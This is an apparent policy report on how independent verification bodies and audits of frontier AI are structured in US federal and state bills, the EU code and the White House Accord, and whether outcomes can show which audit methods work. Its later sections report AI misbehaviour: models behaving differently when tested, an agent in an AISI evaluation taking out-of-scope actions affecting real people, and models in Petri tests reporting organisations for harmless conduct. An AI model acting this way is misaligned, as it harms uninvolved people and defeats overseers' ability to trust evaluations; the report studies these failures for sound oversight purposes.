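In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, OpenAI bases its case for a public institution on resources that companies lack, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These would matter in testing whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The best test would focus on the steps where amateurs usually fail, but a government that knew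 those steps would have good reason to keep them secret. A private body could hire people with security clearances, though government would still decide what they could see.

OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to go through evaluation by the US testing centre before release, once the centre has enough staff and money. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block the release. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Between releases, outside assessors certified by the centre would check matters such as security, models used only inside the company, and how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. Developers could also bring in other testers, because OpenAI does not want "a single institutional gatekeeper".

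These terms are comfortable for a developer. They also leave out the power to intervene before a dangerous release, which Leicht most wants the state to keep in reserve.

Ball objects that a central regulator would be too slow and would give lobbyists a single target, and both objections apply here too. OpenAI's blueprint partly concedes the problem of speed, since it calls for special hiring rules, competitive pay and the release deadline. While the centre remains small, that deadline could leave the compulsory evaluation with little effect. If ten models arrived in a year and the centre could finish only four evaluations on time, developers could release the other six without an evaluation.

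On the second point, OpenAI would have the centre's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official. That would help the centre get cooperation from other agencies but also put its work closer to politicians. Britain's AISI shows that a public body can test models well. Ball could fairly reply that interest groups have little reason to lobby AISI because it can't compel developers to do anything.

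His argument is therefore much stronger against a regulator with broad powers over AI than against a public laboratory that tests for a few weapons risks. A medical association might want to influence rules for AI that gives health advice, but it has nothing obvious to gain from changing a test about nerve agents.

### Who would choose the tests

| Proposal | Who would choose the test methods | What government would decide |
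|---|---|---|
| Weil's compulsory insurance | Each insurer, or a testing firm it hired | How much cover developers must carry and whether insurers can pay; oversight of risks too large to insure |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with developers' help at first and federal agencies' help on national security | How to supervise the body, and when to make its tests compulsory |
| The three companies' planned authority | Undecided, though the authority would set standards and auditors' qualifications | Nothing, under the September plan |
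| OpenAI's federal blueprint | The government testing centre, for its own evaluations and for the methods that certified assessors use | Which developers must take part, but not whether they may release a model |

Only Weil's proposal gives assessors about as much freedom as Ball would. OpenAI's blueprint nearly reverses Hadfield and Clark's division of labour. Fathom criticises OpenAI for having government set only the audit methodology, because a shared method specifies how assessors measure safety but not how safe a model must be. Two assessors could agree that a model raised novices' performance by 16 percentage points, and the developer would still decide whether that was too much.

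## How much current laws, bills and agreements prescribe

Legislators have begun to turn these proposals into law. Between July and September 2026, Illinois and California enacted laws on outside AI auditors, members of Congress introduced a bill to license IVOs, and six companies signed the White House Accord. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is about a year older. The texts differ on who sets the safety goal, who chooses the methods, what minimum requirements they set, who selects and pays the body, what the developer gains or risks, and how a body can lose its licence.

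### Two outside checks in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two separate checks. A compliance audit establishes whether a developer does what its published safety framework promises, and an IVO assessment establishes whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. For example, if a framework promises that skilled testers will spend ten hours trying to jailbreak every new model, the compliance auditor checks whether they did, and the IVO decides whether ten hours is enough.

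| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The largest developers would need both. In a compliance audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

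Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out a gap in its size limits. A developer has to exceed both figures, so a company that had spent $12 billion on research but sold nothing would escape the IVO assessment and the compliance audit. King would make either figure sufficient. He also objects that the government could raise, but never lower, the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model. A developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could then fall outside the law altogether.

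### Who would choose the IVOs' methods

An organisation that wanted an IVO licence would submit a plan to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would list the benchmarks, metrics and methods the organisation proposed to use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them. Alder could propose a cyber range and Birch an uplift study, and the under secretary could license both, which is close to the freedom Ball wants.

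The under secretary must find "every element" of the plan adequate to ensure that the models an IVO assesses are acceptably safe. No plan could pass if this were taken literally, because an IVO can only recommend safeguards and the developer may refuse to adopt them. A more workable reading is that the plan must be good at detecting weak safeguards. Even on that reading, an under secretary who rejected Birch's plan because its novices had only an afternoon with the model would in effect be telling the next applicant to allow longer.

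The under secretary must also issue minimum requirements for all assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill leaves their level of detail open. They could briefly cover staffing and access and leave the methods to the IVOs, or they could make particular cyber ranges compulsory. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the under secretary's power to make rules as "narrow", but the under secretary could use it to settle most of the dispute about methods in either direction. King's main argument for the bill is that it keeps today's technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. It does, but the regulations could still contain them.

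The bill's definitions settle some of the disagreements between Alder and Birch. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Birch's standard, which counts any theft above $1 million as serious, would therefore cover far more than the law required. Alder's hospital attack would count only if it could do harm on the scale the bill specifies. Both bodies would have to examine internal models, since the bill's duties extend to a developer's own use of them.

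The definition also affects the choice of baseline. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. That favours comparing the new model with a search engine rather than an older AI model. Comparison with an older model gave a much smaller gain in Birch's study. But the exclusion covers only information, not other help, such as correcting a novice's faulty code. Another clause refers to assistance that is "not publicly available". An IVO could argue that help from any model people can download is publicly available, and use the smaller gain.

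### Reports, deadlines and emergencies

The bill is much more exact about procedure. An IVO sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish the report with any justified redactions.

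If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce the findings. These rules mostly govern process and would work equally well with Alder's tests or Birch's.

An IVO would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if it decides that a model falls short of the required standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew them by making a new finding each time.

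"Imminent" is hard to apply because the bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that could help build a weapon poses a present risk even if nobody is likely to try for years. On that reading, an IVO would have to refer nearly every model that failed its assessment. An IVO that took the word in its ordinary sense might wait for evidence of an actual plot, which it would rarely see. The bill could usefully prescribe more here, since two IVOs with identical test results could disagree about whether to refer a model to the secretary.

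Outside an emergency, a bad assessment would not stop a release. A developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, or misleading the government about its response. But the bill sets no penalty for answering the IVO's recommendations on time and declining to follow them. The bill lets the under secretary close this gap by making some corrections compulsory.

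Developers would get no safe harbour in return, but the bill would give IVOs legal protection. If a model caused a catastrophe, injured people or their families could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, proven by clear and convincing evidence, and not at all if it had followed its legal duties and the government's guidance. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could still try to sue the developer, but it could not sue the IVO that had found the model acceptable, however careless the assessment. This protection may persuade more organisations to become IVOs, since few could afford such a claim. But it also means an IVO, unlike an insurer, would risk little of its own money if its assessment were wrong.

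### How an IVO would lose its licence

Because lawsuits are largely ruled out, the IVO's licence matters more. The under secretary would have to revoke it if the IVO's plan was misleading, or if the IVO seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or breached its legal duties.

An IVO also loses its licence if the models it verified fall short of the required standard, unless it can show that it reported the weakness, recommended a correction that would have been good enough, and was ignored. Suppose Birch reports that a developer's monitoring software does not cover its preview version and recommends extending the software to cover it. If the developer does nothing, Birch keeps its licence, but it would lose the licence if it had recommended only a monthly spot check and that would not have been enough.

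The exception is fair, since an IVO cannot make a developer act. But it also gives IVOs a reason to report every possible weakness, which could make the important ones hard to find. The developer, which chooses the IVO, would prefer it to report fewer. An official also might not close one of very few licensed IVOs.

An IVO loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, even if it has followed its approved plan. This rule comes closer than any other in the texts to Ball's hope that private bodies will keep inventing better ways to regulate. It depends on the under secretary being able to recognise an obsolete method.

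### Whether an IVO could tell if benefits outweigh the risk

All these duties refer to one standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Congress would therefore set the goal, as Hadfield and Clark recommend, and leave the means to others, but the standard would be difficult to apply.

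Suppose a new model is likely to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the worst plausible misuse is a pandemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, so the benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of a pandemic is below one in 500 a year. The model passes under Alder's estimate of one in 1,000, which gives an expected harm of $10 billion a year, but fails under Birch's estimate of one in 200, which gives $50 billion.

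Neither body could run a test that would settle which estimate is right. An uplift study might show that the model helps novices through certain laboratory steps, but estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic also requires guessing how many people would try to cause one, how many would get past the remaining steps, and how far the disease would spread. Reasonable experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on each guess.

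The benefits are hard to estimate too, and an IVO staffed by security testers and biologists would have no special skill at estimating them. The developer would have the best data but also an incentive to be optimistic. An IVO would also have to decide what to compare the model with. If customers already have an older model that is nearly as good, the new one might add only $2 billion a year of the $20 billion. With the $2 billion figure, the model fails even on Alder's estimate of the risk. The bill does not specify which figure to use.

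Even with perfect numbers, the standard would allow some surprising results. In Alder's version, the developer may accept a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a million deaths. Ten such models would together create a chance of about 1% a year. Once the benefits exceed the risk, the standard requires nothing more. A further safeguard costing $100 million that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm, yet the model would pass without it. A court deciding a negligence case would normally ask whether such a precaution was worth its cost. Adding the same test to the bill would make the standard stricter. It would also make the standard easier to apply, because an IVO could often judge whether one safeguard was worth having without first estimating the model's total value.

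IVOs would probably rely on something they can measure, such as how long the safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and treat a good result as proof that the benefits outweigh the risk. That is sensible, but the national standard would then constrain them much less than it appears to. Each IVO would in effect decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, subject to the under secretary's minimum requirements.

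### Objections to the federal bill

Obernolte and Trahan published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that under this draft, large developers would have undergone IVO audits twice a year, but no federal agency could have vetoed a model's release.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Patrick Hedger, director of policy at the technology industry group NetChoice, said that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that not relying on IVOs was riskier.

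That reply compares two dangers but offers no protection for a company's secrets. The bill introduced in July is more specific. It would let developers impose narrowly tailored confidentiality rules on an IVO and keep trade secrets out of the published report. It would also exempt assessment reports held by the government from freedom of information requests. The under secretary and the attorney general could still read everything, so a company that distrusted the government would have grounds to object. But an IVO that could not see the records could assess the model little better than an ordinary user could.

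Another common complaint about regulation is its cost to small companies, and the bill's sponsors respond by exempting these companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups the red tape. Smaller firms that train frontier models would still have to publish reports on those models and disclose serious incidents.

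Other parts of the industry were less critical. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the July bill as part of a continuing conversation and did not object to the IVOs, but it did not endorse the bill.

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. This may be the more serious criticism. King reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the US testing centre, which would have licensed the IVOs. The July bill moves the licensing to the under secretary and authorises no money for it. The only fees it creates are for running a register of developers. The under secretary would need specialists to judge every element of every plan, and Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

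The July bill would also override some state laws. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information, undergo outside audits or report incidents related to catastrophic risk. More than 200 state legislators opposed the broader override in the June draft. The sponsors' summary names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, federal audits could replace the Illinois audits before any of the Illinois audits had taken place.

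### California's SB 813

SB 813 began as something close to Ball's proposal and ended as a voluntary list of approved auditors, as successive digests of the bill show. Under the spring 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, based on their own plans for reducing risk. A developer certified by one of these bodies would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. An amendment in May reduced this defence to a rebuttable presumption. Later that month, the bill stalled in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

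Senator Jerry McNerney revived his bill in January 2026 without any legal protection for developers. The June version would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one to reward AI systems that went well beyond it. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of that version reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the standards would be advisory or would become binding in practice.

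Legislators removed the commission in August. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 to 6, and the Senate approved the changes by 39 to 0. Unlike the version that failed in 2025, the bill they passed does not offer developers a real legal benefit or give private bodies real power over them.

The final law gives a state department, the Government Operations Agency, until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. Applicants submit their own benchmarks and methods, as they would under the federal bill. The agency judges their expertise and independence, using existing standards and working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

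The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. The law lists factors these procedures should cover, including conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity, but not harm caused by systems an IVO has approved. An IVO that kept good records but consistently missed dangerous models could lose its designation only if the agency decided that these failures called its competence into question.

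No developer has to hire an IVO. The clause that makes an audit relevant in court refers to the audit rather than its findings, so a developer could in principle cite an audit that went badly, although the plaintiff would presumably then ask to see the report. This is a small reward for hiring an IVO, so California has kept Ball's scheme voluntary but removed most of the incentive to take part.

A companion law will affect auditors more immediately. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who wants to offer or carry out certain AI audits in California must first join a state register, with some exemptions for accountants. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for a year afterwards, which would have made auditors more independent but made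 it harder to recruit from a small pool of specialists.

The Chamber and other business groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct. Some industry opponents of auditing have therefore asked for more prescription, at least of the auditors, though this demand also suits companies that would rather not have audits yet.

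Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. Lawmakers elsewhere have considered smaller experiments, including a pilot with up to five IVOs in Connecticut and a study in Virginia.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

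Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The audit duty begins in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts to take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

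The audits resemble the federal bill's compliance audits. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its published safety framework, and explains any important departures. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and evidence. These details would let the public tell a thorough audit from a thin one, as Brundage and colleagues want, but the developer has to publish only a high-level summary. State officials can see the full report.

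The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That works in accounting, where auditors have spent decades writing down their standards. Frontier AI has no such agreed standards yet, so Alder could call a three-week test accepted practice and Birch could say the same of a five-month investigation. Auditors will lose this freedom once some organisation writes a standard that most of them adopt. The authority that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write that standard, in which case the companies would have written the rules for their own compulsory audits.

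Illinois does not license auditors, so it cannot punish a careless one by revoking its licence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies of this size, and a developer could owe as much in three days under the federal bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law.

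### The European code and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it has a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to doing their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it could also benefit a developer that did not look very hard.

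The code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art" and gives examples of suitable methods, including question sets, attempts to break safeguards, and uplift studies. Alder's range and Birch's study could both qualify. As with "generally accepted" practice in Illinois, the required method changes when experts change their minds, without a new law. Under the code, each developer sets out the level of risk it considers acceptable and justifies it to the EU's AI Office, whereas the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets one standard for all developers. The EU does not license the evaluators.

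The White House Accord of September 2026 prescribes the least. As of early December, the six companies had until 31 December 2026 to have outside auditors and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for their internal controls. The Accord specifies no audit method and, as professional auditors have complained, does not define who counts as an auditor, so a company could meet the first deadline by hiring almost any firm.

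Like Ball's proposal, the Accord leaves methods open, but it also omits the process rules he would impose. If six auditors used six methods and published nothing about them, nobody outside the companies could learn from the experiment.

Under all five texts, the developer chooses the organisation that checks it and would normally pay for the check. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that government grants or a pooled fund pay evaluators instead, so that they would not depend on any one developer. The Assembly's privacy committee quotes this proposal in its analysis of SB 813. None of the five texts adopts the proposal, although it would not require government to choose the evaluators' tests.

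| | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Law; IVO criteria due by January 2028 | Law; audits begin January 2028 | Voluntary code, in use | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Who sets the goal | Congress | No new safety goal | Mostly each developer, in its own framework | Each developer, which must justify it | Not stated |
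| Who chooses the methods | Each IVO, if the under secretary approves | Each IVO, which lists them when it applies | The auditor, within accepted practice | Developers and evaluators, at the state of the art | Not stated |
| What minimum is fixed | Reports every six months; minimum requirements for assessments still to come | Expertise and independence | Annual audit with set report contents | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | Hiring an auditor |
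| Who selects and pays the body | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What the developer gains or risks | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; possible suspension of a model | May mention the audit in court | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Simpler proof that it complies with the AI Act | No stated legal reward or penalty |
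| How a body loses its licence | Misconduct, unsafe models it failed to warn about, or obsolete methods | Misconduct, conflicts of interest or doubts about competence | No licence | No licence | No licence |

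## Would results show which methods work?

Ball wants different ways of regulating frontier developers "put into trial and competition with one another", and takes no side on which is best. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 allow such a trial, since under both an applicant proposes its own methods. But people can learn from a trial only if they can tell afterwards which method did better. Otherwise, a body with a useless method will keep its licence as easily as a body with a good one.

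### When rules about results work

Hadfield and Clark would license private regulators that can show they achieve the results government has set. Most of their examples are harms that happen often, such as fraudulent bank transactions, illegal posts and accidents involving self-driving cars. Suppose two private regulators each oversee cars that drive 100 million miles a year on similar roads, and one group of cars has 300 accidents while the other has 400. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000, so government could learn within a year which regulator's clients were safer without needing to understand either regulator's methods.

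Results are not always so easy to interpret. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long studied performance-based regulation, another name for outcome-based rules. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he called the reasons for using it "largely theoretical and conjectural", because researchers had produced little evidence on how well it works. He argues that it can work badly, and even create new problems, when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance it requires.

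He also shows that outcome-based rules differ in ways that affect how well they work, such as how close the required outcome is to the harm lawmakers want to prevent. A rule that "no model may contribute to a catastrophe" prohibits the harm itself, but an inspector can't check compliance beforehand. A rule that "safeguards must withstand skilled testers for ten hours" is easy to check, but a model could meet it and still help somebody build a weapon.

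The schemes also differ in who bears the burden of proof, and that party is at a disadvantage when there is little data. Under Ball's scheme, the commission would have to prove that a body had been negligent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO whose clients' models fell short would have to show that it was not to blame.

Even a good measure can mislead if the people being measured know when the test takes place. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, drew a similar caution from the company's diesel scandal. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced the car's emissions until the test ended. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The rule set a precise limit and left the engineering to the company, much as Ball's supporters would like, and the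 cars passed for years. The fraud came to light after researchers measured emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. AI models can also behave differently during testing.

### What years without a catastrophe can prove

Supporters of these schemes worry most about catastrophes, which nobody expects to happen often. Suppose six frontier developers work under licensed bodies for three years and none of their models causes one. Those 18 developer-years without a catastrophe may not show that the bodies' methods work, because there might have been none anyway.

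If each developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of 18 clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)^18. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^18 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%

So the record can't rule out a yearly risk of 15% for each developer. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six would cause a catastrophe in the following year would be about 63%. Showing that the yearly risk was below 1% would take about 298 developer-years without a catastrophe, because 0.99^298 is roughly 0.05. Six developers would need about 50 years to accumulate that many.

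The 15% is only an upper limit, and the clean record is some evidence that the risk is lower. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 5% equally likely would now think 1% about twice as likely as 5%. That's useful, but weak support for renewing a licence.

The calculation also makes two generous assumptions. One is that the developer-years are independent, but developers copy each other's safeguards, and a new jailbreak may work on models from several companies. If a safe year for one of the six developers always meant a safe year for all, three years would give three observations instead of 18, and the upper limit would rise from 15% to 63%.

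The other assumption is that the risk stays constant. Suppose instead that it doubles every year as models improve, from 1% for each developer in the first year to 2% in the second and 4% in the third. The six would still have a 65% chance of getting through all three years without a catastrophe. By the fourth year, that clean record would come mostly from models no longer in use, and with each developer's risk at 8%, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 39%.

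Comparing two bodies is even harder. Suppose each body has two clients, and Alder's method holds each client's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe to 1%, while Birch's holds it to 2%. After ten years, there is a 55% chance that neither body's clients have caused a catastrophe, so the two records would be identical. There is a 27% chance that only Birch's clients have caused one, and a 6% chance that both bodies' clients have. There is also a 12% chance that only Alder's clients have, which would make the better body look worse. The licensing authority would have to decide on renewals long before ten years had passed, and by then both bodies would probably have changed their methods several times.

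### Near misses and test results

Disasters are too rare to show a trend, so airlines and nuclear plants record more frequent events: equipment faults, emergency shutdowns and mistakes that someone caught in time. The frontier AI equivalents are results from model evaluations and near misses, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment but does little damage.

Near misses are useful only if somebody finds them. Suppose Alder's clients report 10 incidents a year and Birch's report 40. Birch's clients may be more dangerous, or they may search their records more thoroughly. The second explanation would be especially likely in the first few years, while companies were still learning how to find incidents. A licensing authority that revoked licences based on these counts would encourage all the bodies to find fewer incidents.

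Failed safeguards can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report on the dangers its models pose, highlights an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier in the classifiers that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons. A classifier that has stopped working looks much like one that has received no harmful requests, unless someone regularly tests it with requests it should block.

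Near misses also have to share causes with the disasters they stand in for. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had considered the plant a good performer, but its routine measures covered things such as unplanned shutdowns, which the slow corrosion had not affected. Similarly, a body that greatly reduced AI-assisted fraud might look very successful while doing nothing to stop models from helping people with pathogens.

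Test results are easier to count, and a few dozen runs can support comparisons that eighteen clean developer-years cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives figures for the evaluation in which AISI found agents acting against real people. AISI had asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11% and 35%. That range is wide, but if a later model took no such actions in 43 more runs, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

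However, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its usual practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The 21% is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. Estimating the relationship between the two rates would again require data from real use.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. The same blog post reports that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated AI research have saturated, which means models now score so high that the results no longer separate a dangerous model from a merely good one. Two bodies that relied on such a test would get the same reassuring result, even if their other methods differed.

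### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how far experts can get with these substitutes. One part of the August 2026 report covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in three steps that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if the company were wrong. For the second step, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, models that researchers deliberately trained to go wrong, and tests of its current models. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow. Its overall rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

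That October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

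Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

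Those reservations affect whether results can identify good methods. If the risk was low because the models were too weak to do much, a developer with poor safeguards would have had an equally clean record. The record would then be little evidence about the safeguards until a more capable model arrived, when it would be too late to use it as a warning. And if a method would probably have rated the risk "low" whether or not it was, that rating is not much evidence of safety.

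Better access helps, but does not remove the problem. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied full drafts and other material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. By November 2026, METR had extensive access again, this time to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment, METR explained that much of the evidence had more than one plausible reading, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

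METR also uses the absence of harm as evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, says METR would have been less confident without the weeks of public use in which no major incident occurred. This evidence is reasonable for faults that appear often, since customers give a popular model millions of chances to go wrong. It is much weaker for an attack that one customer in a hundred million might attempt, or for a model that misbehaves only when it has access to its developer's own computers.

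A licensing authority comparing Alder with Birch would be relying on opinions like these. They are valuable, and METR has been willing to disagree with a company that gave it access. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. But readers have to examine METR's reasoning to decide whether its opinion is right, because no later event is likely to show this.

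### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried a similar division of labour with houses. Its Building Act of 1991 led to a national code that set out the results buildings had to achieve. Outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause damage, but a builder could use any design that an inspector accepted as likely to keep it out. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve plans and inspect the work.

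During the 1990s, a Mediterranean style of house became fashionable, with flat roofs, little or no overhang, and smooth plaster-like cladding fixed close to the frame. Many builders also began using framing timber without the usual preservative. Rain got in behind the cladding and could not drain away or dry out, so the frames rotted. The houses looked sound from the street, and owners often discovered the damage only years later. The problem became a national scandal in 2002.

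In 2009, seven years after the scandal broke, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the fault affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Its range for the number of homes was 22,000 to 89,000, so the number of wrong approvals was still uncertain by a factor of about four.

Careless and careful inspectors had the same record until the damage appeared. If a certifier approved 1,000 houses a year and first heard of rot after five years, it would already have approved 5,000. But builders could see immediately which certifiers were quick and cheap. When owners began to claim compensation, insurers withdrew cover from the private certifiers, and owners turned to the councils, which still had money. Parliament rewrote the law in 2004, and the councils took back the certifiers' work.

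The case is a serious warning for anyone who wants to judge private bodies by results, but the leaks can't be blamed entirely on private certification or outcome-based rules. Councils also approved many of the leaky houses, and apartment buildings around Vancouver rotted in much the same way, at about the same time, under a more prescriptive code. In both places, inspectors judged walls by how they looked on the day of inspection. Moisture readings from inside a sample of new walls might have exposed the fault within a year or two under either kind of code.

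A frontier AI developer may also look sound on the day of the audit even though a thief has copied its model, or a flaw in training has left the model with a weakness that only a rare instruction brings out. Developers replace their models every few months, so the audited model would probably be out of date by the time harm exposed a bad audit. The auditing body could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had since improved its method.

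### What automated auditing has found so far

Ball expects AI to improve regulation, and auditors have started to test this. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, uses one AI model to play users and simulate the software around the model under test, and a second to score the conversations. Anthropic first ran it on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios. One finding was that some models tried to report an organisation for wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A small team could not have written and read that many conversations by hand in the same time. But a Petri score is one model's judgement of another, and a person still has to read the conversation to check whether the score is fair.

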